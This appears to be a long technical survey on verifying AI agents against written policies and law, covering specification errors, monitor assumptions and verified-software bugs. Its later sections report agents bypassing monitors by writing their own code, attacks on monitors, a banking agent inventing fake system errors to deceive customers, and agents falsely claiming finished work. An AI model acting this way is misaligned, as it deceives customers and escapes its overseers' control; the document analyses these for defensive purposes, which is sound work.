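Translating a rule into a formula can lose a connection between two facts. Under the τ-bench airline policy, the agent may compensate some passengers with a certificate worth $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight or $50 per passenger for a delayed one. He and colleagues restate this correctly in English, but their formula, as printed, requires only that the amount be the number of passengers times either $100 or $50. A separate formula requires the agent to have looked up a flight that was cancelled or delayed. Neither formula links the amount to the flight's status, so the agent could give three passengers on a delayed flight $300, when the policy sets $150, without violating either one.

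The policy also requires the agent to offer a certificate only if the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation. None of the 24 airline formulas covers this condition, which depends on the conversation.

Other formulas are stricter than the policy. In the shop, SOTERIA requires an agent that has identified a customer to look up at least one order before transferring her to a human. The τ-bench policy doesn't require this. The rule probably discourages agents from giving up early, which was a common failure in He and colleagues' tests. But an agent would have to look up an order even when the customer's question had nothing to do with one, and it could never transfer a customer who had no orders.

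As with faulty tests, it is harder to notice that a rule is too loose than that it is too strict, because an overly strict rule lowers task success while an overly loose one leaves conformance at 100%.

### How much of a policy can be formalized

A 2026 review of 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only high-level goals, so 85% had no verifiable requirements. Engineers who want to formalize a policy therefore often have to write one first.

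The reviewers then examined the requirements in the benchmarks τ²-Bench, CAR-bench (which tests in-car assistants) and MedAgentBench (which tests agents that work with medical records). They judged that symbolic checks, which apply fixed program rules instead of a model's judgment, could enforce 74% of the requirements. Simple checks would be enough for 95% of those, or about 70% of all the requirements.

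The 74% is a share of the requirements in three benchmarks, not of agents' actions, of violations or of the harm that violations cause. Each requirement counts once, whether it concerns the format of an order number or the release of a patient's records. If the most harmful violations fall under the other 26%, a company could enforce three-quarters of its rules and prevent much less than three-quarters of the harm.

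The figure is also weak evidence about statutes. The people who write a benchmark policy know exactly which tools the agent has, and they want each task to have a definite right answer. Legislators write for people and situations they can't list, and often choose a standard so that a regulator or court can apply it later. Statutes also impose duties that never appear in an agent's trace, such as training staff or reporting a data breach.

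Even where a program can enforce a requirement, someone has to formalize it correctly. The refund rule is easy to enforce by program, yet two research teams' translations of it give different results for Mia's PayPal account.

### How people check a formalization

No proof can show that a specification matches an English sentence, so people have to check the specification by reading it, comparing it with other translations of the sentence, or testing it on cases whose answers they already know.

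For SOTERIA, He and colleagues checked the language model's draft mainly by comparing it with each policy, clause by clause. They checked that every rule about changing data had at least one formula if a program could enforce the rule on a trace. The final set had 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. These counts are a poor measure of coverage because some formulas repeat one rule for several tools. For example, six of the shop's formulas all require the agent to identify the customer before it makes a change.

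This work took only a few hours per benchmark, but it left errors that He and colleagues later corrected while auditing their results. They don't report how many errors they corrected. Running the agent had in effect tested the specifications too, and a company would also need to test its own.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's specifications from the policy, the tool descriptions and a worked example. On the ordinary tasks, Qwen3-8B's conformance and task success were identical with the generated and handwritten rules. They print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and consider both correct. They say the generated one is longer because it makes extra checks.

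The handwritten rule also requires the profile to belong to the customer whom the agent has looked up, while the corresponding clause of the generated rule accepts any customer ID as long as some lookup by email has succeeded. The extra checks add little, because Claude joined six of them with "or". Each requires the agent to open a profile before making one kind of change, such as a cancellation, and is automatically true if the run contains no such change. A run therefore violates the combined condition only if it contains all six kinds of change and violates the check for each one.

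Rules for other tools may make up for this, but the identical scores are weak evidence that they do. Customers in the ordinary tasks have little reason to ask for someone else's profile, so a rule that failed to protect it would score just as well.

Comparing several translations of a statement into logic can catch mistakes that a single translation misses, though not a misreading that they all share. An, Bayless and colleagues use this method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). In their system, language models turn a policy into logic, with optional human guidance. To check a statement against the policy, the system can translate the statement several times and test whether the translations are logically equivalent. The paper reports soundness above 99%, meaning the system very rarely accepts a statement that doesn't follow from the policy.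 Soundness doesn't measure how many correct statements the system fails to confirm.

The third method is to test a formalization on cases that experts have already decided. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, used it for building rules in Singapore, where designs have to satisfy thousands of requirements. Their system writes a Python program that checks a digital 3D model of a building:

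1. Experts rewrite a requirement from the building code as an unambiguous series of logical steps in plain text.
2. They label the relevant elements of one model, for example by marking a staircase as a pass or a fail.
3. One language-model agent plans the checking program, another writes it, and a third runs it and reports where its labels differ from the experts'.
4. The agents revise the program until all the labels match or they have used 30 rounds.
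5. The researchers run the finished program on a second model with different elements, whose labels the agents never saw.

The second set contained 270 labeled elements across ten requirements. The score was the number of elements that the experts and the program labeled the same way, divided by the number that either had labeled. ARCHER averaged 0.85 over four language models, compared with 0.47 when an agent wrote the program without access to the building model or labels. With GPT-5.5, ARCHER scored about 0.98 and cost $4.59 per requirement. The smallest model, which ran on a single local machine, reached barely half of GPT-5.5's accuracy.

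These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper's formula picks each run's best version of the program by its score on the held-out cases. A company without expert labels for its new buildings couldn't do that. The samples are also small, with an average of 27 held-out elements per requirement. Even if a program labeled all 27 randomly chosen elements correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 10%.

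Most of the legal interpretation also happened before ARCHER started. The experts had already resolved the ambiguities in step 1, so the scores measure how well the agents turned clear instructions into code. This work is still useful because even a simple dimension can be hard to define. According to the paper, a program can measure a parking space in several plausible ways, depending on how the designer has drawn it. The experts could also label an element "manual check" if geometry alone couldn't settle the case, as with an oddly shaped staircase. The program then has to identify the element as one that a person should judge.

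### A monitor for the GDPR

The same division between legal judgment and mechanical checking appears in C-Trace, a run-time monitor for agents that handle personal data. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, encode four duties from the GDPR. C-Trace records an agent's messages and tool calls as a series of events, and labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. It then checks the following:

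| Duty | What C-Trace checks | What the company decides beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | An opt-in for a purpose comes before any use of personal data for it | Which purposes need no consent |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose is on a declared list | The list, and the purpose of each tool |
| Data minimization | A tool call contains only data listed as necessary for its purposes | Which data each purpose needs |
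| Erasure | After a person's erasure request, no event discloses that person's identifier | Any exceptions |

Most of the legal judgment is in the right-hand column. In the paper's main example, a shopping assistant, the company lists an email address and an order number as necessary for customer support. If it also listed a government ID, C-Trace would let the agent collect one. The GDPR allows some processing without consent when a company has a legitimate interest, but the company must weigh that interest against the person's rights. C-Trace lets the company mark a purpose as exempt without checking whether the company has weighed the two properly.

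C-Trace's erasure check covers only part of the duty. The GDPR requires a company to delete the data, which is a liveness rule, but C-Trace enforces only a safety rule against later disclosure. An agent that deleted nothing would pass as long as it never mentioned the person again. The check could also block a harmless message that confirmed a deletion and repeated the customer's email address.

Good records can make a consent requirement easier to write as a formal rule. In one attack, the user claims that she agreed to marketing the day before and asks the agent to sign her up. C-Trace ignores the claim because only an opt-in recorded by the company's own consent system counts. Agent-C's record of a customer's approval is weaker evidence because the agent itself writes the record.

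C-Trace has to infer other facts from the conversation. A program called an extractor looks for personal data in messages and in the text that the model passes to tools. C-Trace must also identify any purpose that a customer's request names and detect requests for erasure. Erasure requests can be difficult to recognize, since a customer who writes "just forget my last order" may want her data deleted or may only want to cancel the order.

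Kahani and colleagues tested how much these inferences matter in four case studies. With perfect extraction, no attack succeeded. They then gave the extractor a 10% error rate for each kind of data, so that it sometimes missed data that was there or reported data that wasn't. Up to 12% of attacks then succeeded, and the monitor stopped up to 16% of legitimate behavior. The four rules were the same in both conditions, so all the new errors came from the facts supplied to them. A company would have to measure its own extractor's error rate on real conversations before it could estimate how often C-Trace would fail.

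Kahani and colleagues also wrote the policy in three formal languages and confirmed that all three versions gave the same verdict on every event. This makes a programming mistake less likely, but the versions use the same lists and interpretation of the law, so a government ID wrongly listed as necessary would pass in all three.

### Rules stricter than the law

Engineers can avoid some doubtful cases by formalizing a rule stricter than the law. For example, if the shop sent every refund to the payment method Mia last used for the order, nobody would need to decide what counts as an existing gift card. The monitor could guarantee that no money went to a stranger's card, even if nobody had settled what the policy's words mean.

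Making the formal rule stricter than the law works for prohibitions, because an agent that does less is less likely to break them. It doesn't work if the customer has a right to what the stricter rule blocks. If the law let customers choose a gift card, a shop that refused to offer one would be breaking it. A company that receives an erasure request may have to delete some records and keep others for tax purposes, in which case neither deleting everything nor keeping everything would comply. Someone then has to decide exactly which records to delete, and the guarantee of compliance depends on that decision being correct.

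What a legal duty requires can also change when a court rules or a legislature amends the law, and the company then has to find every formula that depends on the old reading. Many companies may not be ready for this. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 practitioners about preparing for the EU's AI Act. The study found that organizations often lacked a structured way to record their obligations and pass rule changes on to projects, though the sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

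## Whether a proof's assumptions hold in deployment

Suppose the shop has formalized its refund rule correctly and installed a monitor to enforce it. The guarantee still depends on assumptions that the proof can't establish. For the retail agent, they include at least the following:

1. Every action the agent takes passes through the monitor.
2. The tools do what their contracts say. A tool's contract states what its inputs must satisfy and what the tool then guarantees about its result.
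3. The records in the database are true.
4. The person who gives an email address is the customer it belongs to.
5. The solver and the monitor work correctly.
6. Nothing relevant changes after the proof.

If the first or fifth assumption fails, the agent may make a forbidden call. If the third or fourth fails, the agent can follow every formal rule and still disclose an order to a stranger. The second failure is harder to notice because the trace looks correct.

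### Bugs around verified code

Software outside AI offers some evidence about which assumptions fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data on several servers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its servers stay consistent with one another. The researchers read the code and tested it for more than eight months, and found 16 bugs:

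| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The protocols that keep the servers consistent | 0 | |
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server that crashed while saving a snapshot of its data could lose the data |
| The specifications | 2 | One check tested a condition that was always true |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program was verified when the prover had crashed |

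Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang, which an operator would probably notice. Five, including three of those nine, could produce incorrect results. One of the 11 arose in code generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct but ran out of stack memory, which the proof didn't cover.

The proofs seem to have prevented many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues searched for such bugs in the verified systems and found none, while users of four mature, unverified systems had reported 12 in a year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. They also concentrated on the verified systems' own code and specifications, so they might have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

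Tests of a verified compiler had a similar result. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and if the translation is wrong, a proof about the original program may not hold for the translated one. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found by testing 11 compilers with randomly generated programs. All 11 sometimes produced incorrect code without warning.

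The compiler CompCert had a machine-checked proof of correctness. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the part that first processes the program, which the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction. Those two did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions. CompCert also had a handful of crashes.

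However, CompCert's optimization stages had none of the bugs that Yang and colleagues had found in those stages of every other compiler. Its main developer extended the proof to cover more of the first stage, partly in response to their reports. They then tested the early-2011 development version for about six CPU-years and found no incorrect translations.

These are only four verified programs, and none is an AI agent. But they suggest the shop should most carefully check the small pieces of code around its monitor, such as the parser that extracts a tool call from the model's text and the function that looks up a payment method.

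### Actions that bypass the monitor

A monitor can only block calls that reach it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that uses its ability to run code to write a function that sends emails directly, instead of using the email tool that the monitor checks. The paper calls the interception of every action "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". A monitor that treats a whole script as one action can also miss a violation inside the script.

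The shop agent in τ-bench has no tool for running code, but a programmer could add one later or let the agent delegate work to a second, unmonitored agent. A simple misconfiguration can also break an agent's isolation from other systems. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

One bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside an ordinary request. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't handle these characters safely when they appeared in a client's input. An agent could bypass a monitor in the same way if the monitor parses a piece of text as one permitted call while the tool parses it as two.

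A call that bypasses the monitor won't appear in the monitor's log, but the shop can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the calls that the monitor approved. Any refund without a matching approval bypassed the monitor. This check only detects a bypass afterwards, so the shop should also keep the password for issuing refunds where the agent can't reach it. Testers can then try to call each tool directly from the agent's environment and confirm that every attempt fails. They should also send the monitor order numbers that contain line breaks and quotation marks.

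### Tools that break their contracts

SOTERIA proves a plan correct by reasoning from the tools' contracts. The verification assumes these contracts "faithfully model tool behavior" (He et al.). A language model drafts the contracts from the tools' descriptions, and people then check them. If a description leaves something out, the contract may leave it out too.

A function's documentation can omit important behavior. Chapar used a standard function from the OCaml programming language to send messages between servers. If a message was too large for a network packet, the function reported an error but kept part of the message in memory and could later join it to other messages. As a result, servers sometimes stored commands that no client had sent. The documentation didn't mention this behavior, so an engineer who wrote the function's contract from it would have had no reason to include the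 behavior.

SOTERIA has a partial safeguard. After each tool runs, the monitor compares the result with the contract and aborts the run if they conflict, for example if the airline's cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't marked as cancelled. He and colleagues explain that after such a conflict, the results of plan verification can no longer be trusted.

This check happens after the tool has acted, and aborting the run doesn't reverse a refund. The check also relies on what the tool returns. If the tool reports that a refund succeeded when the payment provider rejected it, the result satisfies the contract and the run continues.

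A faulty lookup tool could do more damage. If the shop's tool for finding a customer by email returned the closest match instead of requiring an exact one, a customer who mistyped her address might be identified as someone else. The agent could then list that person's orders and open one, and the monitor would approve each step because the customer ID matched throughout.

If a call fails in SOTERIA's strict mode, for example because the network times out, the agent receives the error and can try again. If the payment provider had already issued the refund before the connection failed, the second attempt could pay the customer twice. A common remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the provider can recognize a repeat.

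IronFleet's code recognized repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that it didn't conflict with their definition of consistency. Whether or not that definition was right, a shop that built its refund system on such a specification would need to know that the proof didn't rule out processing the same refund request twice.

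Engineers can test a contract by running the tool on a copy of the database, then directly checking that copy and a test account at the payment provider. They also need to introduce faults deliberately. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and produces false system errors. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed it after studying those bugs, so this rate is little evidence of how well it would detect unknown ones.

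### False records and impostors

Agent-C looks up an order's payment method in the shop's data and assumes the record is correct. If an employee attached the order to the wrong customer, or an old record lost a digit when the shop changed databases, the monitor would approve a refund to the wrong place even though the proof would still be valid.

A record can also be correct when the monitor reads it and wrong a second later. Suppose two agents handle the same return, one by chat and one by email. Both check that no refund has been issued, and then both issue one. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that this never happens. In the monitoring product that Kaptein and colleagues describe, information shared between agents takes time to update, and they acknowledge that the product may miss violations when many agents act at once. The shop can prevent the double refund by locking the order until the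 first agent has finished. Testers can check the lock by starting both refunds at the same moment.

The shop can't estimate its error rate from complaints alone, because customers won't report all of these errors. Someone whose refund never arrives is likely to complain, but someone who receives two may not. The shop could instead compare a random sample of orders with the payment provider's records. If 300 orders all match, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong records is about 1%. At that rate, 1,000 of every 100,000 refunds could rely on a wrong record, and the proof's guarantee would not cover them.

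Customer identity is harder to check. The trace is the same whether Mia Garcia or a former partner supplies her email address, so neither a monitor nor a program that scores finished traces can distinguish the two cases. Ordinary benchmark tasks don't help either, because their instructions assign the simulated customer an identity.

Some rules limit the damage from a false identity. An impostor can't profit much from a refund that must go back to Mia's card. But the impostor can still read what she bought, and perhaps redirect a package if the agent can change delivery addresses. Mia might notice a missing package but never learn that someone had read her orders.

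The shop could hire testers to impersonate customers who have agreed to take part, using only what a friend or relative would know. If the testers succeed too often, the shop could email each customer a code before the agent opens any order. The guarantee would then assume that whoever reads Mia's email is Mia. That is a safer assumption, though it fails if she shares an inbox or someone steals her password.

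### Faults and attacks inside the monitor

The solver and the monitor are programs, and they can fail while appearing to succeed. The IronFleet distribution included a prover with incompatible libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The tool that ran the verification read the first message, which listed no errors, and stopped before the one reporting the crash. As a result, the tool accepted any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. Both faults were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

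An agent's monitor needs to treat a crash or a missing answer as a refusal. Agent-C does this when Z3 runs out of time, but the code that carries out the refusal is also part of the trusted base. Such code can mishandle failures, as Verdi's recovery code did. If a restarting server couldn't open the file containing its saved data, the code treated the file as nonexistent, and the server could respond as if its earlier operations had never happened.

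If a monitor lost its trace in the same way, the result would depend on the rule. With no record that Mia had identified herself, it would block her next request, which would be annoying but safe. It might also approve a second refund that a rule should have prevented, because the record of the first would be gone.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend that, if the law requires the guarantee, the company block every action while the monitor is unavailable. This protects compliance, but it also lets an attacker stop the agent from serving anyone by overloading the monitor.

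Someone might also attack the monitor itself. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a compromised monitor "could approve prohibited actions". Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, which is developing the product they describe. But the danger is easy to see. A fraudster who can edit the refund rule doesn't need to persuade the language model of anything, because the monitor will approve the forbidden call. The monitor is also an attractive target because every agent in the company may depend on it.

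Kaptein and colleagues want every policy check to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same decision. An auditor could then recompute past decisions from the log and an untouched copy of the rules. This would expose an altered refund rule, unless the attacker had also altered the log. The shop should therefore keep the tools' own records where the monitor can't change them. Those records contain customer data, so they need protection too.

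For accidental faults, the simplest check is to submit a call that the monitor should block. Fonseca and colleagues tested the verification tools in a similar way, giving them tasks that should fail and checking that they did. The shop could use a test account to request a forbidden refund every hour and raise an alarm if the monitor allowed it.

Engineers could also adapt the method that Yang and colleagues used to test compilers. The researchers compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the correct output in advance. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same incorrect output. The shop could similarly generate millions of random traces and compare the verdicts of two independently written monitors. This would catch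 programming errors, but not a mistake in a rule that both monitors shared.

### Changes after the proof

A monitor's guarantee still holds if the language model is replaced, but a change to a tool can break it. Agent-C's refund condition accepts any payment ID that contains "gift_card" and relies on the return tool to reject cards that aren't in the customer's profile. If a programmer later rewrote the return tool without that check, the monitor would still approve the same calls, but some refunds could go to strangers' gift cards.

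Running the proof again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rule and the monitor haven't changed and the proof never included the tool's code. An ordinary test would reveal it by requesting a refund to another customer's gift card and checking that the tool rejects the request. The shop could write a test like this for each promise made about a tool, then run them all before accepting a new version.

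Someone also has to notice a change. Kaptein and colleagues suggest computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when the company registers an agent. The monitor recomputes the hash at the start of every task and blocks the task if the agent's definition has changed. This would catch an edited instruction or an added tool, whether the change was accidental or malicious. It wouldn't catch new code behind a tool whose name and description stayed the same, or a change at the payment provider. A changed hash doesn't show whether the change matters, so a person or a set of tests still has to determine that.

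Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule for a while without enforcing it, to see which calls it would block. They also recommend recording which version of the rules produced each decision. If the shop finds a mistake in a rule months later, it can identify every refund that the faulty version approved.

Fixing known bugs may still leave others. Fonseca and colleagues found the stack-memory bug after applying fixes for two bugs in how Verdi handled large messages. It appeared when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others and tried to catch up.

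### An assumption nobody had written down

A list of assumptions can itself be incomplete. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the network's access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers published a security proof for this handshake in 2005. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described a flaw that he and Frank Piessens had found in the handshake:

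1. The device receives the third message, sends the fourth message and then installs the key.
2. An attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter that numbers its data packets.
4. The device sends new packets with numbers it has already used. The encryption is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key, so the attacker may now be able to decrypt some packets.

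With some encryption methods, the attacker could also forge packets. Every Wi-Fi device the researchers tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack. Windows and iOS resisted this version because they violated the Wi-Fi standard by ignoring the repeated third message.

The attack didn't contradict the proof. The key stayed secret and the handshake still confirmed the identities of the device and the access point, as proved. But the proof didn't model when the device should install the key. The main encryption method had a separate security proof, which assumed that packet numbers never repeat. Both proofs were correct within their scope, but neither covered the step where the handshake passed the key to the encryption.

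Researchers later built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers. The model reproduced the attacks, and the researchers used it to prove that certain countermeasures stop them. Formal methods could deal with the missing assumption once people had recognized it.

The shop's list of six assumptions could itself be incomplete. If the shop introduced a 30-day limit on returns, for example, the guarantee would also depend on the monitor's clock. A clock set to the wrong month would let the agent accept late returns, and the log would show them as on time. A tester could find this error in a few minutes by changing the clock, but only after someone thought to ask where the monitor gets the date.

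## What can go wrong while every formal rule is kept

Suppose every assumption behind the shop's guarantee holds and its specifications match its policy exactly. The monitor then blocks every forbidden call, but the agent can still tell a customer something false, misjudge a case or leave a request undone. It can also treat two groups of customers unequally overall, even if the rules permit each decision.

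### Invented system faults

A monitor on tool calls doesn't check whether the agent's messages are true. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes how a banking agent at J.P. Morgan AI Research behaved when it had no permitted way to help. The research began with an early test of an agent built on GPT-4o, which would not give out billing information until the user entered a one-time password. One user wrote that "the LLM connection will die" unless the agent complied. The agent replied with a Python error message and sent two more like it as the user kept asking. When the user offered the password, the agent carried on normally.

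The researchers believe the agent invented the errors, because no such exceptions existed in the system. That is hard to confirm. A real fault is conceivable, because a common Python library prints messages in this format when repeated calls fail, and a content filter blocked some of the researchers' experimental prompts. But the memory addresses in the messages contain the letter w, which can't appear in a real address. The controlled experiments that followed are better evidence, although none reproduced a fake crash.

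In those experiments, an automaton restricted the agent's actions, and the researchers deleted the step that led to the customer's bill. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Its instructions never mentioned system errors, so any talk of them had to start with the agent. The researchers then closed off honest answers level by level:

| Level | What the agent's prompt adds | Turns with an invented fault |
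| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | Threats and hints, with every honest answer still possible | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | Alerts against disclosing data | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | No billing data, and no dropping the assigned character | 8 of 60 |
| 6 | No knowledge of bank policy to cite | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | No retractions, plus sample excuses and fragments of error messages | 29 of 60 |

Up to level 3, the agent often escaped the difficulty by disclosing information from its prompt (62 times) or by breaking character (26 times), for instance admitting that it was an AI. The automaton did not stop either behavior, because both were only text. At level 5, the agent blamed a slow "hand-off between the main customer record system and the billing module", though its prompt described only a records screen that was still loading.

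Rodríguez and colleagues also ran eight longer sessions of 60 turns each, half at level 5 and half at level 7. The agent invented faults in six of them, starting between turns 11 and 32. It did so in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. In six single trials, the researchers gave the agent the customer's real balance partway through. It used the figure if it hadn't yet invented anything, but ignored it after two or more turns of invention.

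These results show that an agent can deceive a customer while an automaton controls its actions, but they don't show how often this happens. The sample is small, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and few customers stay for 60 turns. The conditions were also deliberately severe. Level 2 allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations, level 3 hinted at strategies of this kind, and the levels appear to be cumulative. The researchers call the inventions spontaneous, which seems too strong for an agent with those instructions. They argue that ordinary corporate rules combined with a database outage would create similar pressure, but they haven't tested this in production.

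Tests on other models have found related behavior, though they did not repeat the experiment. *AgentDecept* (2026) put nine models under pressure in 477 task variants, each matched with a version without pressure. Deception rates varied substantially between models, and the false reports included claims that work was finished when execution had failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disables a file-reading tool, among other obstacles, to see whether an agent admits that it couldn't open the file. The broken tools in *DecepEval* (2026) return explicit error messages, so the agent only has to report them. In these last two tests the agent can still answer honestly, unlike at the bank's level 7.

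Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 tasks with customer records. Four of the systems scored 10.5 to 11 points higher when graded only on their replies than when graded on their replies, actions and the final records together. An agent can pass the first grading and fail the second without saying anything false, but a customer who reads that a refund is on its way can't tell whether the agent requested it.

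An evaluator can catch many of these falsehoods by comparing the conversation with the log. If the agent reports a timeout in the billing system and the log records a successful response, the report is false. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a second language model could make this comparison, though they haven't tested the idea.

Better specifications can also help by giving the agent something true to say. Before deployment, engineers can search the automaton for states in which the agent can neither fulfill the request nor truthfully decline it, then add a fixed message or a transfer to a person. In the bank experiments, the agent playing a compliance officer invented nothing at level 5, apparently because its formal manner allowed it to say it wasn't authorized to comment.

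### Wrong judgments in the correct form

In a drug plant, an agent might read a report of contaminated raw material and label the case MINOR, MAJOR or CRITICAL. In Rombach and colleagues' design, the surrounding program checks that the label is one of these three and that a CRITICAL label leads to a notice to the regulator. If the agent misreads the laboratory results and labels a critical case MINOR, both checks pass, because MINOR is an allowed label and the second rule requires nothing for minor cases. The regulator may therefore not be notified, even though no rule was broken.

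The corrective plan can fail in a similar way. If a supplier's faulty seals let the contamination in, a plan to retrain the warehouse staff might have every required field filled in and the right person's approval, yet the next delivery could be contaminated too. Rombach and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A program can easily verify a plan's format, but that check catches few bad plans. A condition such as "the plan addresses the root cause" would catch far more, but formal methods alone can't verify it.

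Engineers can narrow the gap where the evidence is numerical. For example, they could forbid a MINOR label whenever a measured impurity exceeds a set limit. They could also require the plan to name the root cause from the investigation, although this wouldn't guarantee that the plan removes the cause.

To find the remaining errors, a company needs to choose cases carefully and have experts label them without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are truly critical, and the agent gives ten of them a lower label but makes no other mistakes. It is right 99% of the time, yet it misses a fifth of the critical cases. Experts who review only the 40 cases labeled CRITICAL will find nothing wrong. Even if they also review a random 100 of the other 960, they have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the ten. For a corrective plan, the best evidence may come months later,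 when the plant learns whether the fault has returned.

A second language model would be a cheaper judge than experts of whether a plan addresses a root cause, but it can get even simpler questions wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. A rule-based program counted violations in the experiments, and Yu, Kim and Choi audited it by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls. The model and the program disagreed on 77 of them. In 30 of those cases, the transcript showed that the model had a fact wrong. For instance, it judged some 23-hour-old airline bookings too old to cancel under a 24-hour rule. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, and in three the program had missed a violation.

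Rombach and colleagues would instead have the agent pass uncertain cases to a person. They discuss conformal prediction as one way to do this. Engineers run the model on past cases with known labels and use its errors to set a threshold. For a new case, the method returns a set of labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set is {MAJOR, CRITICAL}, for example, a person decides. The 95% is an average over all cases and assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so the rate could be much lower for rare critical cases. They present this as a research direction and report no error rates.

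### Tasks left undone

An agent that refuses every request breaks no safety rule but completes none of them, and real agents show a milder version of this failure. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 165 tasks had explicit prohibitions. The 16 systems attempted these tasks 2,640 times and obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts, but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In 644 attempts, the agent did nothing forbidden and still failed. On tasks without prohibitions, the systems succeeded in 82.1% of attempts, though the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways.

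Checking an agent's calls alone doesn't always reveal a failure. In Banerjee, Lan and Cao's tests, one agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its calls and their order all passed the checks. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155.

Blocking forbidden calls might make an agent less likely to finish. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, examined this on τ-bench with two small open-weight models in 2,970 runs. In the version with the strictest checks, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked it against the policy. If the check failed, the model could revise its proposal. After three rejections, the system accepted the last proposal anyway, so it offered no guarantee. A safe success in the following table is a run that reached the right final state without a violation:

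| Model and tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks | Safe success without checks | Safe success with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checks barely changed overall success, and safe success stayed below 5%. They also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, the "tax" in the title. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, raising the limit on conversation length from 15 turns to 30 lifted success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain.

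Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can recognize violations but agents can't recover from a rejection. Their data also suggest a simpler cause. Over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures on the shop tasks involved made-up identifiers. When one customer was reluctant to share personal details, the agent searched for "John Doe" at zip code 12345. The verifier's printed instructions told it to approve every search for a customer, including this one. A better specification could supply the missing rule by requiring every identifier to come from the customer or an earlier tool result, which is much the same remedy that Sah and colleagues propose.

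Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but note that it rests on a single study and needs replication. The finding also doesn't establish that a formal monitor would have the same effect, since the verifier was a small language model that eventually gave way. Task success rose along with conformance in most of the tests of SOTERIA by He and colleagues.

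Yu and colleagues measured how a monitor that runs no language model affects task success. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, the monitor raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts from 21.2% to 34.4%. Success on the shop tasks fell by about two points, which could be chance. According to *Reason Less, Verify More*, blocking calls helps only where a program can tell from recorded data whether a call breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise allow the violation, and the tasks tempt the agent to commit it.

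Outside these customer service tasks, the same kind of monitor reduced the completion of legitimate tasks by up to 76 points on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden attacks. One of the monitor's rules allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or already paid. This blocks payments to an account number that an attacker has planted in a document, but it also blocks payment of a real bill when the account number appears only on the bill, because the rule doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

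Before deployment, engineers can look for rules that are too strict by replaying correct solutions through the monitor. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the monitor refused none of 49 changes replayed from the airline benchmark's reference solutions. In live use, it refused one flight change that appeared in those solutions, because the agent asked for it before upgrading the ticket. The policy allowed the change only after the upgrade.

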